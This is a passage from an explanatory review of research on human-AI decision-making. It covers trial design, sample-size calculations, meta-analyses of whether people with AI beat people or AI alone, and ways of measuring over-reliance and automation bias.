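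A test of complementarity also needs the accuracy of the AI alone on the same cases, scored against the same reference standard. This comparison needs no extra participants. Wang and Baiocchi point out that even in a live trial, researchers can run the program on unassisted cases and record its recommendations without showing them to the decision-makers. Scoring those recommendations can be harder because the human's decision can determine which outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels. For example, nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge detained would have reoffended if released.

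Advice may also help for reasons unrelated to its content. It prompts people to think again, and people who believe a clever system is helping them may try harder. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers told them to expect poor performance from it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments with an assistant that did nothing. In one, researchers told some participants that a system was adapting to their physiological signals and told others they had no such system. In the other, each participant worked under both descriptions.

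A trial of advice can add a third group with a placebo adviser, which looks like the real one but provides no information. After each case it might display "Analysis complete. Please review your answer." Suppose accuracy is 75% unassisted, 77% with the placebo adviser and 80% with the real one. Two of the five points gained come from the prompt to review and participants' belief that they are being helped, and three come from the content of the advice.

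Random recommendations would make a poor placebo, because people would follow some of the wrong ones and the real advice would look better by comparison. Participants also have to believe that the placebo is real advice. Deceiving doctors who are treating real patients would be hard to justify, so the design is best suited to test cases.

### Graders, outcomes and reporting

People in a trial of advice usually know whether they are receiving it, but the graders don't need to know. Blind grading, which Goh and colleagues' trial used, can stop an expert who admires AI from marking assisted answers generously, though it may fail if those answers contain recognisable chatbot prose. Researchers can also withhold the study's design from participants. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers did not know the design or the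 mix of cases, so they had no special reason to watch for the AI's false alarms.

Researchers should also specify the main outcome before they see the results. A trial might measure accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, time and confidence. If advice affects none of them and the five measures are independent, the chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers who chose their main outcome afterwards could present that chance result as a real effect.

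Two guidelines cover what medical researchers should report about such choices. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues) is for early, small studies in which a system's advice affects real patients. Its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones cover topics such as safety, the people who use the system and how their performance changes as they learn. A comparison group is optional because studies of this size can rarely show whether care has improved. Researchers may also still be adjusting the system, and doing so during a later comparative trial would make its results hard to interpret.

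*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, a checklist for randomised trials. It adds 14 items to the 25-item CONSORT 2010 checklist, which already covers the prespecified outcomes, the reasons for the sample size and whether graders knew who was in which group. Under the new items, researchers also report the version of the algorithm, how they selected its input data, how its output contributed to decisions and any analysis of its errors. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the underlying checklist.

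*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial met 90% of the guideline, although only 10 trials reported using it. Researchers often left out the algorithm's version, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to the product now on sale. Vasey and colleagues caution that complete reporting does not make a study sound. Researchers can satisfy the sample-size item by admitting that they recruited whoever was available.

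### The trials researchers have run

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found 274 trials in 246 papers. Of the trials, 75.2% took place in a laboratory or used vignettes (written test cases), and the other 24.8% were in real settings. Medicine accounted for 54.4% of the trials, and general or abstract tasks for another 22.6%.

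Researchers randomised by decision-maker in 189 trials (69.0%), by single decision in 52 (19.0%) and by groups of decision-makers in 11 (4.0%). Another 21 turned out to be before-and-after comparisons with no randomisation. Trials had a median of 89 decision-makers and 28 decisions per decision-maker. Only 51 trials examined whether the effect of advice changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped.

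Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, searched for the papers, screened them and made a first extraction of the data. Wang then checked the extractions by hand, removed 43 of the 289 papers that Elicit had included, and made 510 corrections across eight items, including 64 to the unit of randomisation, 95 to the type of design, 71 to the number of decision-makers and 137 to the total number of decisions. The published figures therefore depend heavily on one person's checking, which could not recover relevant papers that Elicit had missed or rejected.

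### How many people does a trial need?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose advice raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, and researchers want 80% power with the usual 5% significance test. If every decision is independent, the number of decisions they need in each arm (each of the two groups) is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

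The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the desired power. The second bracket measures how much right and wrong answers vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

But decisions by the same person are not independent, because a skilled radiologist tends to be right on many scans. Suppose the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 10 percentage points in accuracy between people. With 28 decisions per person, the required number grows by a factor of:

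1 + (28 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.35

Each arm now needs about 2,560 decisions, or 92 people, for a total of 184 people. A trial with 89 people making 28 decisions each has only about 44 people in each arm. It has roughly a 50% chance of detecting the five-point gain and reaches 80% power only for a gain of about seven points. A null result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that the advice does not help.

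Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With 280 decisions each, the trial would still need 59 people per arm, and no number of decisions could reduce that below 55, because more decisions don't balance the skills of the two groups.

Crossover designs need fewer people because each participant is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between people cancel out. If everyone makes 14 assisted and 14 unassisted decisions, and advice helps everyone equally, about 74 people are enough in total. The 89 people who are too few for a parallel trial would therefore be enough for a crossover trial. But Wang and Baiocchi classified only 65 of the 189 trials that randomised by decision-maker as crossover, and the other 124 as parallel.

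If advice helps some people more than others, a crossover study needs more participants. Most of the experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed had 2 to 16, and none of the researchers explained how they chose the number. With six readers and hundreds of scans, researchers can measure precisely how advice affected those six, but they learn much less about how it would affect anyone else.

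## Do people with AI usually beat people alone, or AI alone?

Most trials of AI advice are too small to answer this question individually, so researchers use meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones. In the two largest, both by the same team, people with AI usually beat people alone. On average, however, people with AI do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

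### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English and describe an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together. It also had to report how well people alone, AI alone and the combination performed, with enough statistics to compare them. The initial search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

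The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, error and quality in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. If unassisted people average 70%, assisted people average 75% and the typical spread is 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

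The same gain in accuracy can produce a smaller g on a short test than on a long one, because luck spreads the scores out more on a short test. If participants' true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a five-point gain gives a g of about 0.33 on a 15-question test and 0.49 on a 500-question test. Some experiments in the meta-analysis used as few as 15 images, and others used as many as 500.

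| Assisted people compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The typical assisted score was therefore between the two solo scores. MIT Sloan summarized the research as showing that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own", which is less precise than the finding. Assisted people scored somewhat higher than AI alone on average, though the difference could be due to chance. They fell short of a stricter benchmark, which uses the better of the two solo scores from each experiment.

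The average effect was below zero, but results varied far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the variance that Vaccaro and colleagues estimated, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI beat the better of people alone and AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

### Who was better to begin with

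A moderator is a feature of a study, such as the type of task, that goes with larger or smaller effects. The strongest moderator was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two sets of comparisons separately:

| Better alone | Comparisons | Assisted people against people alone | Assisted people against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
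| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The two figures in the bottom row match because they measure the same thing. When the person is better alone, beating the better of the two means beating the person, so any augmentation is also complementarity. When the AI is better alone, assisted people must close the whole gap between themselves and the AI before they can beat it. They gained more from these stronger AIs (0.73, compared with 0.39 when the person was better), but on these averages they closed only a little over half the gap.

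People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as another reason for the pattern. This would fit the experiment in which people did well with advice on birds and less well with advice on hotel reviews. But the meta-analysis does not measure how well people told good advice from bad, so it cannot separate this explanation from the difference in benchmarks.

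The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, assisted people fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or computer code, they exceeded it by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them. The difference may be partly due to the AI of the time being worse at creation tasks, since assisted people beat AI alone by 1.07 in those tasks and by only 0.22 in decision tasks.

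Explanations of the AI's answers made almost no difference. People assisted by AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.25 when they saw explanations and 0.21 when they did not. The shortfall was 0.12 when they saw how confident the AI was and 0.29 when they did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a later meta-analysis, also found that explanations add little to AI advice. In that meta-analysis, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

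### How far to trust the average

The figure of −0.23 depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was better alone in 67% of the comparisons. Averaging the effects for the two groups, −0.53 where the AI was better alone and 0.39 where people were, and weighting each by its number of comparisons gives the overall figure of −0.23. If people had been better alone in 58% of the comparisons instead of 33%, the average would have been zero. A referee warned in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published correspondence about the paper, that studies tend to focus on tasks that AI does well.

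The same referee argued that average performance is the wrong test where rare errors are disastrous. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, two of them fatal. A person who catches both fatal errors but adds five harmless ones lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 98.7%, yet most people would still want that person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues responded that measures should account for how serious each kind of error is, and that augmentation is the better standard in high-stakes settings. But their estimate of augmentation is also based on average performance, so the same objection applies to it.

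Taking the better of two measured averages also sets the benchmark slightly too high. Suppose people alone, AI alone and assisted people are all truly right 75% of the time, but chance typically moves each measured average by 3 points. The higher of the two solo averages will be about 76.7%, so assisted people will seem to fall short by 1.7 points. If participants' scores vary by 15 points, that is a g of about −0.11. This bias is serious only when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, so it can explain little of the shortfall in experiments where the AI was far ahead.

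Complementarity can also appear by chance. Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2026) reanalysed experiments by Bansal and colleagues that had shown complementarity. They treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool to test whether the result would hold for new questions of the same kind. The result held for two review-classification tasks, but not for the law school admission questions.

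The participants and settings also limit the findings. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, provided 164 of the 370 comparisons. When working with AI, they fell further short of the better of person alone or AI alone than other participants did (0.29 against 0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found that all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online studies, and none from people doing their ordinary work.

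The requirement to report the performance of AI alone also excluded many studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical research, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, but 31 of them did not report the AI's own performance, so they could not test whether people with AI beat AI alone. Studies that report it may differ from the rest, for instance because their authors were confident in the software.

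Selective publication is a greater concern for augmentation than for complementarity. The estimated gain over people alone, 0.64, may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared people with AI to the better of people alone and AI alone. They add that a preference for publishing successes would have raised that result, which was negative anyway.

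### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues argue that the average is low partly because participants had little chance to learn when the AI was right. They checked the 74 papers for features that the original analysis had not examined, including practice trials, the number of cases and whether participants were told the correct answer afterwards. Two researchers coded each study independently. In the typical study, participants completed 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

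| Comparisons | Assisted people against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The evidence that feedback matters was weak across all studies but stronger among studies that gave explanations, where the data raised the odds that feedback makes a difference by a factor of 21. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to judge the AI only if they also find out when the AI was wrong. This could be why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis, which did not separate studies with feedback from those without. However, only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and the interval for their estimated effect includes zero.

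The apparent benefit of feedback is a correlation between studies. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but also used an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes it easier for the two together to beat the better one alone. If other feedback studies did the same, feedback would appear to help even if it had no effect. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the original moderators in turn, and the direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 models. That makes several single explanations less likely, but it cannot rule out a combination of them or a difference that nobody coded. An experiment that varied only the feedback would show whether it helps on a given task.

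Feedback is also easier to provide in a laboratory than at work. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from accurate, quick feedback and poorly when it is noisy or late. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### Newer systems, similar averages

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current language models, and in 65 of the comparisons researchers only simulated an AI. There were signs of improvement over time. The average effect of combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. If better AI had driven the rise, experiments with newer systems should have found that people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone.

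Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included AI alone. In these, people with AI averaged 0.35 below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

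AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company audited samples of their decisions, agreeing with 90% of those made at screening and 83% of those made on full papers. It also checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers audited samples too, but describe those checks as small. Errors in single papers are unlikely to reverse an average over hundreds of comparisons, but systematic mistakes about which papers qualify could shift it.

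Other meta-analyses cover narrower areas, and most can speak only to augmentation:

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Assisted people against people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Creative tasks | 28 studies, 8,214 participants | Better, with a g of 0.27 |
| Clinicians with language models | 10 studies | Uncertain |
| Cancer imaging | 23 studies | Slightly better, but not significantly |

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that AI alone and people alone were about equally creative. This suggests that people with AI may beat both, but the comparison is indirect because it draws on different studies. People with AI also produced much less varied ideas (g = −0.86), which matters to a company that wants many different ideas but may not matter to one that needs a single good idea.

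The medical evidence is limited, despite the number of studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only two studies of diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled sensitivity was 79% with AI and 66% without, and specificity was 87% with AI and 82% without.

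Riedl and Weidmann offer the clearest evidence that people with AI can beat both people alone and AI alone. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 71% alone and raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough for them to outperform the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 39% alone but raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

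By contrast, in Bansal and colleagues' data, where people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply, assisted people did worse than unassisted people on every question the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation lets people get more from an AI than its first answer. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Conversation is also not enough by itself, since the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial could talk with GPT-4 and still scored far below GPT-4 alone.

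### What happens as AI pulls ahead

AI alone now outperforms people on many more tasks than in 2023, so more decisions are now of the kind where the average assisted person did worse than the AI alone. The thousand-case example shows why this can happen even if people judge advice as well as before. Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI's. When the two disagree, the person follows 80% of the AI's good advice and 40% of its bad advice.

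| AI alone | Assisted person | Gain over person alone | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.2% | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| 80% | 83.6% | +13.6 | +3.6 |
| 90% | 88.8% | +18.8 | −1.2 |
| 95% | 91.4% | +21.4 | −3.6 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, its advice helps the person more, but the person with AI stops beating the AI alone once the AI is right more than 87.5% of the time. To beat an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone who follows 40% of its bad advice must accept at least 65% of its good advice when they disagree with it. To beat one that is right 95% of the time, they must accept about 93%.

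People may also correct an AI less when it is much better than they are. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven clinical case studies and calls this a "dominance trap". Suppose the person in the example accepts 95% of the 95% AI's good advice and 80% of its bad advice. Their accuracy rises from 91.4% to 94.3%, but they now catch only 7 of its 50 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 21. A hospital that relied on the person to catch dangerous errors would lose most of that protection, and would not see the loss if it measured only average accuracy.

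When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, it matters mainly where the AI could decide alone. In those cases, dividing the work may be better than having a person review every answer. In one experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, an AI classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have, and passed the rest to a person. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, their combined results were better relative to both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone.

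That association is exploratory, and some divisions of labour can work badly. In another of the 2024 experiments, people edited an AI's draft summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

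## How is over-reliance measured?

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know whether the advice was wrong and what the person would have decided without it. Many common measures leave out one or the other.

Some researchers ask people how much they trust or rely on an AI, but the answers may not match what people do. People short of time may follow advice they distrust, and people who generally trust a system may still reject one of its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

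### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements where the person switches to the AI's answer. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them, neither rate depends on whether the advice was right.

In the earlier thousand-case example, the person is right on 700 cases and the AI on 800. They agree on 620 cases before the person sees any advice, so even someone who ignored the AI would have an agreement rate of 62%. Suppose two people with this record, Ana and Ben, each switch to the AI's answer in 206 of the 380 disagreements.

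| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Switching rate | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 80% | 45% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 90% | 30% |
| Final accuracy | 87.8% | 71.0% |

Ana uses the AI well, but Ben accepts wrong advice more readily than correct advice and does barely better than he did alone. A researcher who recorded only agreement and switching would think they used the AI the same way.

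The two rows that separate them are the paired measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

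In the notation used earlier, these are *r* and 1 − *k*. Either measure can mislead on its own, as the researchers' experiment illustrates. They paid 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced that answer.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
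|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without highlights, participants kept right answers despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time and gave them up 28.1% of the time. They adopted correct advice at almost the same rate, 29.6%, so they were mostly just keeping their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, participants adopted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.5% of the wrong advice, which is better evidence that they could tell the two apart.

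The researchers also described the 29.6% as severe under-reliance. However, they had chosen the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, compared with 86% of the full collection. Its advice on these reviews was no better than guessing, so people who mostly ignored it lost little.

The paired measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. As a result, neither measure would record automation bias in a doctor who starts with a wrong impression and stops looking once the AI confirms it.

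Other researchers use a looser count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten treated any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person had thought at first. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast scans, counted automation bias in a similar way. By this count, Ana over-relies in 74 of the 200 cases where the AI is wrong, or 37%. But she would have been wrong in 60 of those 74 cases without the AI, which misled her in only 14.

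### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone values a house at $400,000, sees an AI's estimate of $500,000 and settles on $430,000. The weight they gave the advice is 30,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight in studies of advice is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

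An average weight of 0.3 can result from very different behaviour. Everyone may move three-tenths of the way to the advice, or three people in ten may adopt it completely while the rest ignore it. The measure also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If a person's first estimate was $400,000, the AI's estimate was $401,000, and the person thought again and settled on $410,000, the weight would be 10.

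In the house example, the weight is 0.3 whether the house sells for $480,000, making the revision an improvement, or for $390,000, making it a mistake.

### How a first answer changes the second

Weight of advice and the paired measures all require people to give an answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one at least some of the time. At work, however, people often see the advice along with the case. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

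*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified everyday images. Participants followed the AI less when they had to answer before seeing its advice, and they were also less accurate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. An experiment in which people answer before seeing the advice may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a workplace where the advice appears immediately.

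Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the same cases to a separate unassisted group. If 80% of unassisted radiologists read a scan correctly, but only 30% of those shown a wrong suggestion do, the suggestion misled about half of those who saw it. Tejeda and colleagues instead built a statistical model to infer reliance from people's final answers.

### Experiments that plant wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in the AI's advice, because an accurate AI makes so few mistakes that an experiment using its real advice would need many cases to show how people respond to them.

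*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
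|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are large, but they combine the harm of wrong suggestions with any benefit of correct ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because its nine readers also read each scan without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable when they read without it, and 23.3% when they read with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false alarms.

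Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a language model in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians were free to ignore the recommendations and use other sources, but about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

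Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, it lowered them by about 28 points on those cases. Bad advice still misled physicians who had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

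### When the evidence contradicts the AI

The participants in those experiments had to detect errors from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead let people see the results of their decisions. They ran two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

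The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect on everyone. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness for each class of patient from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

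| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only 48% of the others. If everyone received the drug, 70% of both groups would recover.

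Participants who followed the classification also missed some of the evidence against it. A typical participant in the second experiment left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little chance to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. Participants' ratings for this class were close to 70 in both experiments, so some may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated ones.

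It is unclear how much of this was deference to AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification they did not present as AI-based. Neither new experiment compared AI labels with labels from another source. In the first experiment, participants' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not predict how they treated patients. Participants had no medical histories or other grounds for doubting a label at the start. The researchers caution against applying the results directly to clinical practice.

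### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors can show that people accept bad advice, but not whether an AI does more harm than good at its error rate in actual use. Suppose that correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in the cases where it is given, and wrong advice lowers it by 40. If half the advice is wrong, as it was for the flawed-advice group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the AI lowers overall accuracy by 15 points. If 5% is wrong, the AI raises it by 7.5 points. Qazi and colleagues had no unassisted group, so even the physicians given flawed advice may have done better than they would have alone.

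Replacing the planted error rate with the real one only partly solves the problem, because people's behaviour may depend on how often the AI fails. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly reliable automation and too little on unreliable automation. People may become suspicious if they see an error in every third case, and stop checking if they see one in every hundred. An experiment with many planted errors could then overstate the total harm from errors while understating the harm from each one.

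The type of error matters too. A researcher may plant a mistake in an easy case that almost everyone would have got right on their own. But if an AI's real mistakes are mostly in hard cases, many of the people who accept them would have been wrong anyway.

Studies in real clinics avoid these problems but provide less direct evidence of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, so physicians were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the test could easily miss an occasional error that a physician accepted.

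### Relying too little

Long before language models, psychologists worried that people ignored good advice from computers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to make numerical estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then gave them advice. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. However, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites research in which people adjusted less towards information when it was described as statistical than when it was described as human.

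The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's advice. Someone can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still prefer their own judgement to both. Professionals who forecast regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

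Physicians in a more recent experiment showed neither aversion nor appreciation. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. Similar adoption rates don't establish that the physicians relied on the advice appropriately, because they could accept too much or too little from both sources.

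Under-reliance can lose more accuracy when the advice is better. If a person's estimate and an AI's have independent errors of the same average size, the ideal weight on the advice is 0.5, which cuts the person's average squared error by 50%. The typical weight of 0.3 already cuts it by 42%. But if the AI's average squared error is only a quarter of the person's, the ideal weight is 0.8, which cuts the person's average squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49%.

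### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

A change to an AI system can raise accuracy without helping people recognise wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. People who follow a random half of its advice get 50 right on average. Suppose a new design leads them to follow only 30 recommendations, all correct. They get 60 right, because they reject all 30 of the AI's mistakes along with 40 correct recommendations. Another design that leads them to follow 90 recommendations and reject only ten correct ones also raises the score to 60, but they now accept all 30 mistakes.

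Explanations often work more like the second design. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased how often people responded correctly to the advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

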